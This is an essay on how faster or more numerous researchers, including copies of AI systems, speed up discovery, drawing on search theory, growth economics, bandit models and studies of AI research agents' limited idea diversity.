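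The guide has to be reliable, though. If it keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, it keeps the solution through all 12 steps only 54% of the time. A guide also takes time to run, but even one that made each check a hundred times slower would make the whole search much faster if it cut the choices at each step from ten to three.

Searchers gain even more if they can tell after each step whether it was right. They then need at most ten tries at each of the 12 steps, or 120 in all, instead of a trillion.

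### Mathematics, software, chemistry and clinical trials

Pure mathematics comes closest to a field where all of the work speeds up. Benjamin Jones expects that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work. A computer can search for a proof and also check it, if the proof is in a form that proof-checking software can read, so a computer that runs ten times faster finds a given proof almost ten times sooner. But the added speed extends the search by only a few steps, so for deep problems a better sense of which steps to try is probably worth far more than speed. If people have to read the proof to be sure of it, their reading time becomes the bottleneck.

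Jones puts software design in the same group, but the evidence from companies is less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, but the amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

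Amdahl's law alone could produce a gap of that size if writing code took less than about 46% of the total time. But the law assumes that the other steps keep their old pace, and here code reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that an update with data to August 2026 still supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

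An automated step can also be the bottleneck. Jeremy D. Miller (2026), in *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development*, writes that automated test runs are now the slowest step in his projects. He had used AI to add many more tests, and the service that runs them limits how many can run at once.

In chemistry, p depends on how much of the making and testing a laboratory can automate. Choosing compounds was rarely the slow part, so a program that only chooses them faster saves little time. A program that chooses better compounds also saves time on making and testing.

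Clinical trials gain the least when other research speeds up. Suppose that finding a compound takes three years and testing it in patients takes seven. Finding it ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 7.3, which makes the whole process less than 1.4 times as fast. Some of the remaining delay comes from institutions. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, and hiring among the slow steps in biology that AI barely improves. Governments and universities could shorten many of these delays, but they can't speed up patients' biology. A trial that tests whether a drug helps people survive for five years takes at least five years.

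## Do more searchers help as much as faster ones?

A funder who can't make a laboratory faster can pay for more laboratories. In the simplest case the effect is the same. If n laboratories search independently and each has a constant hazard rate h, their hazard rates add up to nh, and the expected wait for the first success is

**1/(nh)**

One laboratory with a hazard rate of 2.5% a week takes 40 weeks on average to make a discovery. Ten such laboratories working at once take four weeks on average, the same as one laboratory in which everything runs ten times faster.

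Adding laboratories can even help more than speeding up equipment. In the earlier example of a five-day attempt, making compounds ten times faster sped up the laboratory only 2.2 times, because the cells still took two days to respond. Ten ordinary laboratories complete ten attempts every five days, since ten sets of cells can respond at the same time.

However, none of the ten laboratories has a result before the fifth day. If one compound in 2,000 works, the formula gives an average wait of five days for 2,000 such laboratories and half a day for 20,000. Half a day is impossible, because a single attempt takes five days. If the discovery requires several attempts, each building on the last, the wait can't be shorter than the total time those attempts take.

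### Distance

Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *The ANTS Problem*, worked out the effect of distance for a group of searchers modelled on desert ants, which hardly communicate once they leave the nest. In the model, n searchers start from the same point on a flat grid and look for a target at a distance D, which they don't know. Moving to a neighbouring point takes one unit of time. However clever the searchers are, the time until one of them finds the target is at least of the order of

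**D + D²/n**

The second term is the searching. The number of points within distance D grows as D², and n searchers can at best divide those points equally. The first term is the walk to the target, which nobody can share. Leaving out constant factors, a target at distance 100 takes this long to find:

| n | n searchers | One searcher n times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
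| 100 | 200 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 |

Ten searchers help almost as much as a tenfold increase in speed. Beyond about a hundred, extra searchers save very little time, and the time never falls below 100, however many are added.

Searchers who can't communicate also have to decide how far to spread out. They cover the same ground if too many stay near the start, but may miss a nearby target if too few do. Feinerman and Korman prove that the group can come within a constant factor of the best possible time if each searcher knows the group's size in advance to within a factor of two. Without that information, even the best strategy takes longer than the best possible time by slightly more than a factor of log n. Searchers who wander at random do far worse. On a finite grid, their speedup grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 wanderers to 10,000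 only doubles it.

Distance on the grid corresponds to *serial depth* in research, the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Possibilities in research usually multiply much faster than the square of the distance, so the flat grid is not a realistic map of it. With ten choices at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion sequences to try, and a million searchers who divide them up finish almost a million times sooner than one searcher would.

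Extra searchers help less if they can tell after each step whether it was right. One searcher then needs at most 120 tries to get through 12 steps with ten options each. Ten searchers can try all ten options at once and finish in 12 rounds, but an eleventh would not speed up the search. A single searcher working 100 times faster would finish within the time of 1.2 rounds.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all include problems that computers can't efficiently split up, because the steps depend on one another. A simulation of a collapsing bridge, for example, has to compute each moment from the one before. More processors can run more simulations at once, but they may not finish any one of them much sooner.

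### Duplication

Searchers also lose time by repeating each other's attempts. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, consider a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. If all the boxes are equally likely and the searchers can't coordinate, each does best to pick at random from the boxes he or she hasn't opened. With 2,000 boxes, one searcher needs about 1,000 openings on average. Ten searchers need about 100 each if they divide the boxes between them, and about 182 each if they can't coordinate. As the group grows, the time needed without coordination approaches a limit of twice the time needed with it.

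The loss is larger if the boxes have an order of importance. It approaches a factor of three for a treasure at a random place in the order, according to *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016), and a factor of four in the worst case, according to *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015). These results give the following gains over a single searcher:

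| How the group searches | 10 searchers | 100 searchers |
|---|---|---|
| They divide the boxes between them | 10 | 100 |
| No coordination, all boxes equally likely | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| No coordination, ordered boxes, treasure placed at random | 3.8 | 33.8 |
| No coordination, ordered boxes, treasure in the worst place | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| They all open the boxes in the same order | 1 | 1 |

Independent searchers can therefore do fairly well without talking to each other, provided that they make different choices.

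Economists' models of growth treat duplication more severely. A standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

**growth rate of technology = constant × (research input)^λ / (level of technology)^β**

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, while λ describes how much the pace of progress responds to more research at a given moment. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is 3.2 times as fast, and if λ is 0.2, only 1.6 times. Economists call this shortfall when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. It applies to adding researchers, but if all the work, including the experiments, ran ten times faster, progress would be ten times as fast whatever the value of λ.

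Most published estimates of λ are low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, doubling the pace of progress takes 32 times the research input. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by labor. An appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates for research inputs from 0.10 to 0.85, most below 0.5. For AI research, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average three estimates to get 1.40, which would mean researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way.

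Estimates that far apart suggest a problem with the measurements. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe several. If research input and technology both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so economists can learn little about λ itself from the records of steady progress they usually have. It is also unclear whom to count as research input. For progress in chess programs, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Since nobody believes that, the data are evidently too weak to settle the question.

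A low λ may also reflect more than duplication. When spending on research doubles, some of the money goes into higher wages, and the additional researchers may be less able than those already in the field. In the box models, repeated attempts reduce the speedup by at most a factor of about four, however large the group. With λ at 0.2, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only fourfold, which is 250 times less than a proportional speedup. Random repetition can't explain a gap that large, so either researchers crowd onto the same attempts or something else holds them back.

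### Discoveries made more than once

There is good evidence that researchers crowd around the same discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries come when a field is ready for them, usually with several people close to making them, and he assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery. The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched for more in a database of over 40 million journal articles. They looked for influential papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors tended to cite the newer paper instead, and then for groups of papers that had displaced the same reference. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, in different mathematical languages.

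In Merton's mathematical model, the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, so very large groups of discoverers are extremely rare. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail in their own data, in Merton's and Simonton's data, and in a database of protein structures. A few problems attract many discoverers, more than chance would produce if researchers chose problems independently.

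The citation measure is a rough guide to whether two discoveries were the same. About 62% of papers in the top 2% on this measure shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected by chance, but two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can be about quite different things. Independence is also hard to establish. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the structure of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data. Because Merton and Simonton collected only multiple discoveries, their lists can't show what share of all discoveries somebody else was about to make.

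Still, when several groups are close to a discovery, adding one more makes little difference to its date. With ten laboratories like the one above, the expected wait is four weeks. Adding an eleventh brings the discovery forward by about two and a half days, and losing one of the ten delays it by about three. If news of the first success takes ten weeks to spread, about two of the other nine laboratories will have made the discovery themselves by then.

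Those repeated successes use effort that could have gone into something else, but they don't delay the first success as repeated failures do. Repeated failures are probably far more common, since only one compound in 2,000 works, but lists of multiple discoveries leave them out because laboratories seldom publish their failures. *Academia x Industry* (2026), which discusses research on computer chips, warns that teams using AI may rediscover the same innovations in parallel. It advises researchers to work out which tools and results will appear anyway and to spend their time on longer-term problems, which is sensible if they can tell which is which.

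### Coordination

A group can avoid repetition by dividing up the work, but that takes time too. Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* extends to teams of people and AI systems, holds that the time spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If everyone spends 1% of their time keeping up with each colleague, a team of ten does the work of 9.1 people, a team of 50 does the work of 25.5, and a team of 100 does the work of one. Real organisations avoid this by arranging the work so that most pairs never need to talk.

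Some work is harder to divide. Lecture slides from UT Austin on AI agents contrast checking separate documents, which many agents can do at once, with repairing an operating system that won't start. There, every agent runs into the same first fault, edits the same code and undoes the others' work. Telling each of them to "fix the compiler" doesn't divide the job, because each agent needs a part it can finish and test separately.

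In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) builds this limit into a model of growth. He begins with the difference between goods and ideas. Twice as many identical factories can make twice as many cars, but two research teams doing identical work learn little more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

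The standard growth equation allows for diminishing returns but sets no upper limit on the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast, and a large enough increase can produce any pace. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory where engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

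Trammell calls such aids *parallelization technology*. It includes whatever helps people or machines divide research, run the parts side by side and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the scarcer of two things sets the amount of effective research:

**effective research = the smaller of research inputs and the amount that parallelization technology can put to use**

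Suppose λ is 0.5 and a field has 100 researchers, but there is useful work for up to 10,000 with its current tools. Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 10,000 makes progress ten times as fast. In the standard model, a million researchers would make progress 100 times as fast as the original 100 did, but with this limit, those beyond the first 10,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

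Trammell thinks that in the past these tools have usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. If he is right, historical estimates of λ can't show where the limit lies, because research has rarely come up against it. The limit would matter most if the number of researchers suddenly grew very quickly, which could happen if AI systems took over research on AI and each improvement made it possible to run more of them. Models without a limit can then produce an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. In Trammell's model, it also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

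| Parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The same as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technology being developed | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, without indefinite acceleration |

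In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe an earlier version in which research input and the current level of technology are weak links, like the tasks in Benjamin Jones's model. They consider this version more realistic than the standard equation but harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues use the standard equation in their calculation but accept that it may fail for very large amounts of research labor, because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

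The standard equation can also be too pessimistic. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that people have become better at working together over time, through writing and more recently the internet. A constant λ leaves out any further such improvement. Much of the difficulty of working together comes from dividing a large project among people who each have only a faint idea of what the others are doing. A single artificial mind four times as large might avoid some of the losses of a team of four.

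### Copies of an AI system

Copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. If one copy finds that an approach fails, the others can know almost at once. Trammell accepts all this and expects that moving from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time gain in how many can usefully work together. But he argues that there would still be a limit, because if the number of copies keeps growing fast enough, it will eventually exceed what the improved methods of coordination can handle.

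The box models support part of his answer. Perfect coordination gains at most a factor of about four over searchers who choose at random. Sharing results helps more when searchers can learn from them, as in Yin and Wang's open programming contests. But sharing can't make an experiment finish sooner. Some of the computations in training a large AI model have to wait for earlier ones, and the largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or more efficient methods.

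We also can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. A model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Copies that think alike tend to try the same things, so their similarity is a weakness as well as a strength. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the lack of variety among today's AI systems a severe limitation, but expects that developers will be able to make copies that differ more than people do.

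Hardly anyone has studied how much all this matters in practice. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and to what extent better coordination tools can raise that number.

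The experiment has to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group reaches the harder improvements sooner, which would make its extra members look less useful than they were. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score would avoid some of this bias. Trammell's longer paper on the model suggests also studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works on its own, different teams could have found them all at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably could have found them only in sequence, and extra searchers would have saved much less time.

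## What does speed achieve when the line of research may be wrong?

Faster or additional laboratories bring a discovery sooner only if they are pursuing the right line of research, and researchers seldom know beforehand whether they are. Suppose a drug laboratory estimates a 30% chance, q, that it has chosen the right protein. This estimate is a judgement, and two well-informed laboratories could disagree about it. If the protein is the right one, the laboratory has a constant hazard rate, h, of 0.1 a year and finds a drug after ten years on average. If it is the wrong one, the hazard rate is zero.

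If the line of research is right and the work runs k times faster than normal, the chance that the laboratory still has no drug at time t is e^(−kht), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it has one is therefore 1 − e^(−kht). Since the line is right only with chance q,

**chance of success by time t = q × (1 − e^(−kht))**

After ten years at normal speed, kht is 1 and the part in brackets is 0.63, so the chance of success is 19%. At ten times the speed, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the chance is 30%. At a hundred times the speed the chance is still 30%, because it can't exceed q, and speed doesn't change q.

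| Speed | Success within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9% | 19.0% | 29.8% |
| 10 times faster | 19.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 100 times faster | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The value of speed thus depends on the deadline. A tenfold speed-up multiplies the chance of success within one year by 6.6, but the chance within ten years by only 1.6, and over 50 years it makes almost no difference. Choosing a better line of research can help more than any speed-up. If the laboratory had picked a protein with an even chance of being right, it would have a 32% chance of success within ten years at normal speed, which is more than it could reach at any speed with the original protein.

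The expected time to discovery is infinite here, because 70% of the time the discovery never comes. Among searches that succeed, though, the average wait falls from ten years to one. Anyone who looks back only at successful projects will see the full tenfold gain, because they leave out the mistaken lines.

### What failure teaches

Speed also has an indirect benefit, which is that a fast laboratory finds out sooner that it is probably wrong. Imagine a thousand laboratories in this position, of which 300 have the right protein. After ten years at normal speed, about 190 of the 300 have found a drug and 110 have not. The 700 with the wrong protein have found nothing either. A laboratory without a drug is therefore one of 810, and only 110 of those are on the right line, so its belief in the line should fall from 30% to about 14%. In general,

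**belief after time t without success = q e^(−kht) / (1 − q + q e^(−kht))**

The belief falls to 5.5% after 20 fruitless years and to 2.1% after 30. At ten times the speed, it reaches the same three values after one, two and three years.

As belief in the line of research falls, the chance of success in a given year falls too, from about 3% at the start to about 1.4% after ten fruitless years at normal speed, although the search itself has not changed.

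All this assumes that fast attempts are as good as slow ones. If a laboratory works ten times faster but its quicker tests miss half the compounds that work, its real speed-up is fivefold, and it needs two years without success to lower its belief in the line to 14%. A search can also get stuck within a line that holds the discovery, for example at a design that no small change improves. The formula then overstates how strongly failure counts against the line.

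### When to give up

Economists use *bandit* models, named after slot machines, to study the decision to give up. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), a player divides time between two arms. The safe arm pays a steady, known income. The risky arm pays lump sums at random times if it is good and never pays anything if it is bad. The first payment proves that the risky arm is good. Until then, the player's belief that it is good falls in the same way as the laboratory's. One example in the paper is a health authority that has an established drug and has to decide how many patients should get a new one.

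The best policy is to use the risky arm until the belief falls to a certain cut-off, and then to leave it for good. For a single player the cut-off is

**cut-off belief = rs / ((r + h)(g − s) + rs)**

where s is the yearly income from the safe arm, g is the average yearly income from the risky arm if it is good, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less future income counts. Suppose r is 5% a year, h is 0.1 as before, and a good risky arm pays five times as much as the safe one. Someone who cared only about present income would leave once the belief fell below s/g, or 20%. Starting from 30%, that takes 5.4 years. The best cut-off is much lower, 7.7%, and takes about 16 years to reach, because a breakthrough would go on paying for a long time. Even with this rule the player sometimes leaves too early. In the example, the player abandons 19% of good arms.

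Keller and colleagues prove that reaching a given belief takes a fixed amount of experimentation, however fast the players work. Ten laboratories that share their results would therefore reach 7.7% in a tenth of the time, about 1.6 years. But to get the best result for the group, they should use some of the extra speed to search more thoroughly, because a breakthrough in any laboratory benefits all ten. Their cut-off falls to 1.2%, which they reach after 3.6 years, still sooner than one laboratory would stop, and they abandon only about 3% of good lines.

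Laboratories that act in their own interest lose the second benefit. Each can see the others' results, so it would rather let them pay for the experiments. If they all behave alike, they stop at 7.7%, the cut-off for a single laboratory, however many there are. They also slow down before reaching it.

### Which line to try first

A laboratory with several possible lines of research has to decide what order to try them in. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his model, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, waiting time and range of possible prizes, and she can keep only the best prize she finds. Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation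 price next, and stop when her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The rule can favour a line that looks worse. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product and has two technologies to develop:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Periods needed | 1 | 2 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
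| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and better on average. It can still try alpha if omega fails, and it saves the cost of alpha if omega succeeds. Long shots with large payoffs are therefore often worth trying early. The advantage is tiny in this case, since starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

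When every line leads to the same discovery, the rule simplifies to trying the line with the highest chance of success per dollar first. The order stays the same if all research becomes ten times cheaper, but it can change if only some lines do. Suppose one line has a 30% chance of success and costs $3 million, while another has a 60% chance and costs $12 million. The searcher should start with the first, which has a 10% chance per million dollars compared with 5% for the second. If the second is mostly computation and its cost falls to $1.2 million, its chance per million rises to 50% and it should go first.

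Pandora learns what is in a box all at once, while a laboratory learns about its protein gradually and can stop at any time. Weitzman did not cover that case, but a similar rule minimizes the expected cost if the lines of research are independent. Under this rule, the laboratory always works on the line that currently offers the highest chance of success per dollar.

He also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. In research it often does, and a failure on one line can make the others look better or worse. If the discovery must lie in one of two lines, with chances of 30% and 70%, then ten fruitless years on the first raise the chance of the second to 86%. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) studies a model of this kind with infinitely many projects. Each failure makes the untried projects look better, so the search never has to end, whereas a searcher with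 a single risky project eventually gives up. But a failure can also suggest that the whole problem is harder than people thought, which should lower their hopes for every line. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) finds that searchers who learn about difficulty in this way may return to an approach they had dropped.

### Leaving on the evidence or on the calendar

Suppose the laboratory also has a second line, which is certain to hold the discovery and has the same hazard rate, but costs 7.3 times as much to work on. Under the chance-per-dollar rule, the laboratory should start with the cheap line and switch when its belief that this line holds the discovery falls to 14%, which happens after ten years without success. If the cheap line doesn't hold the discovery, the laboratory spends ten years on it and then an average of ten on the second line, so the discovery takes an average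 of 20 years.

If all the work runs ten times faster, a laboratory that follows the evidence leaves the first line after one year and needs one more year on average, so its wait falls from 20 years to two. A laboratory that leaves only when its ten-year grant runs out needs 10 + 1 = 11 years. The same speed-up gives a tenfold gain in the first case and a 1.8-fold gain in the second, and even with unlimited speed the second laboratory would wait ten years. If we include the cases where the first line turns out to be right, the average wait falls from 17 years to 1.7 for the laboratory that follows the evidence and to eight for the one that waits for its grant to run out.

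AI systems can ignore evidence even though they have no careers or grants to protect. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases. An agent that behaves like this could collect ten years' worth of negative results in one year and still continue the same line of research.

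Explicit stopping rules may help. *SelfAI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of agents that reviews the whole series of results so far and ends a search when more trials seem unlikely to be worthwhile. On 12 tasks, the system generally wasted fewer trials than the alternatives, although the best results were often nearly the same. Larger language models did not reliably do better, because many kept exploring other options and settled on one late, while some stopped too early. Much of the work was tuning the settings of a given method, so the results are better evidence about when to end a series of trials than about when to abandon a hypothesis.

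### Ten searchers and one choice

In the box models, searchers who repeat each other's attempts at random lose at most a factor of about four in time. Searchers who share a mistaken choice of line can lose the discovery altogether. Suppose there are ten possible lines, each with an independent 30% chance of leading to a solution and a hazard rate of 0.1 a year if it does. Ten laboratories can all work on one line or take one each:

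| Ten laboratories at normal speed | After 1 year | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one line | 19% | 30% | 30% |
| Each on a different line | 25% | 88% | 97% |

The ceiling is 97% in the second case because the chance that all ten lines are mistaken is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The difference between the two cases is small in the first year and grows as the laboratories on the shared line use up its potential.

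Copies of one AI model tend to think alike, so they are likely to resemble the first row. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The copies looked for ways to train a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one, and they could share findings and code. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. When the researchers gave each copy a different starting direction, the group improved faster and ended with a better result. The directions could be quite vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, one copy was advised to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another to think about reweighting the data.

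A single system can also narrow its search over time. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a language model edits a program, runs it, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Over 500 rounds, the wording of the edits stayed as varied, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, gains on the target score were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. A modified loop prevented about 69% of the loss of variety by favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-repeats, and backtracking when gains on the separate tests lagged too far behind.

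Using models from different companies seems to help only modestly. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses based on published papers in materials science and biology. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. If each distinct idea were a separate line of research with a 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be at most about 64% with one model and 72% with ten, compared with 97% for ten independent lines. This is only a rough guide, because ideas worded alike can still differ in whether they work.

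*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out, and they stayed closer to the papers the systems started from than later human work did. They were less spread out in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Five AI agent frameworks and five language models produced overlapping ideas, even though the prompts asked for novelty. However, a 7.5% gap is modest, and four of the five models were fairly small.

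Models from different companies can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation may exist because certain questions were hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how much more models agree than expected can change drastically with the assumptions about how independent models would behave.

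*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) offers some contrary evidence. It tested two AI agents on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already analysed. In 20 runs each, Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. But the researchers had supplied the question and the data, so the agents were varying their attempts within one line of research. The ceiling depends on the choice of direction, and the experiments in which AI systems had to make that choice mostly found too little variety. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that people can correct much of this with little effort, at least when they can name several sensible directions.

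### Failures that nobody publishes

A failure lowers belief in a line of research only among people who hear about it. Suppose the protein is the wrong one and five laboratories try it in turn, each for ten years. If they publish their failures, the second laboratory starts with a belief of 14% and the third with 5.5%, so the later ones will probably choose something else. If nobody publishes, each starts with 30%, and together they spend 50 years on the wrong protein. Working ten times faster would cut this to five years, but all five laboratories would still try it.

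Companies have a reason to hide dead ends from their rivals. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms competing on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. Each can move to a safer but less valuable line. A firm that discovers the dead end switches secretly, because it gains if its rival keeps wasting effort there. Secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a good line. If it has found nothing and has seen no patent from its rival, it may suspect that the rival has already left, and leave too.

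Akcigit and Liu contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked on an unsolved problem on a public blog. They solved a more general version of it in 37 days, partly because nobody had to repeat anyone else's failed ideas. For companies, Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments in advance and use them to reward firms that disclose dead ends. Citing an industry report, they also attribute most of the time and cost of developing a drug to firms repeating each other's early failures. That is hard to believe, since trials in patients take years for any drug.

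AI models inherit the gaps in the published record. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on more papers can't fill these gaps, because papers leave out failures. They cite a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on chemists' unpublished failed reactions. The model then chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did.

Within one organisation, the remedy is fairly easy. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a system that stores the results and lessons of past experiments and consults them before deciding whether to pursue, revise or reject a new direction. If the records aren't enough to decide, it runs a small pilot experiment first. For use across organisations, Bisht and colleagues suggest a public register where AI systems would have to record each hypothesis before testing it.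 Recording a hypothesis would take almost no effort, but companies would have to give up the secrecy that Akcigit and Liu describe.

### Answers outside the search

The 97% ceiling for ten lines holds only if the lines are independent. Suppose they all rest on one assumption, such as that the disease begins with a faulty protein, and that this assumption has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each line has a 50% chance of holding the discovery, so each still has a 30% chance overall. The ceiling for all ten together is then just under 60%, and adding more lines of the same kind can't raise it above 60%.

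Failure can also reveal a false assumption. After one fruitless year on all ten lines, the chance that the shared assumption is false rises from 40% to 52%, and after ten years it reaches 97%. At ten times the speed, the laboratories get to 97% in one year. But they can draw this conclusion only if they began by allowing that the assumption might be false. If they are certain that the answer lies somewhere among the lines they have thought of, each failure makes the remaining lines look better.

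*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A *known unknown* is a candidate that a search can describe and make predictions about but has not yet tested. An *unknown unknown* is beyond what the search can currently describe, reach or predict. The paper calls testing known unknowns "exploration" and reserves the word "discovery" for changes that bring new candidates within reach. In these terms, faster testing speeds up exploration but does not by itself produce discovery.

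Yu and colleagues' system combines a language model, which proposes candidates, with a statistical model that predicts how well each will do and how uncertain the prediction is. It improved a program for training neural networks 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone did. It also found antibody designs with 18% lower binding energy, where lower is better, and did over 60% better at designing molecules to meet several goals at once. In all three tasks, though, people had fixed the score and the type of candidate in advance. The results show that the system searches well, but are weaker evidence that it reaches ideas other methods could not have stated. Yu and colleagues exclude problems where nobody can yet specify the search space, the test or the objective.

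Experiments sometimes lead researchers to answers they had no way of looking for. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The pattern came from a new kind of ordered material, the quasicrystal, and Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have discarded the pattern as an error. Faster experiments should turn up more anomalies of this kind, along with many more that really are errors, and somebody has to decide which ones to follow up.

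## When does a fast search stay stuck?

Much research proceeds by small improvements. A chemist changes one part of the best compound so far, tests the result, and keeps the change if the new compound does better. Even on the right line of research, this kind of search can stop before reaching the discovery, because a change that looks like an improvement may lead away from it.

### Many peaks

Suppose a chemist can swap one chemical group for another at two positions on a compound. The present compound scores 50 in a test. Changing the first position alone lowers the score to 30 and changing the second alone lowers it to 40, but changing both raises it to 90. A chemist who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 50. The present compound is a *local peak*, a solution that no small change improves, although better ones exist.

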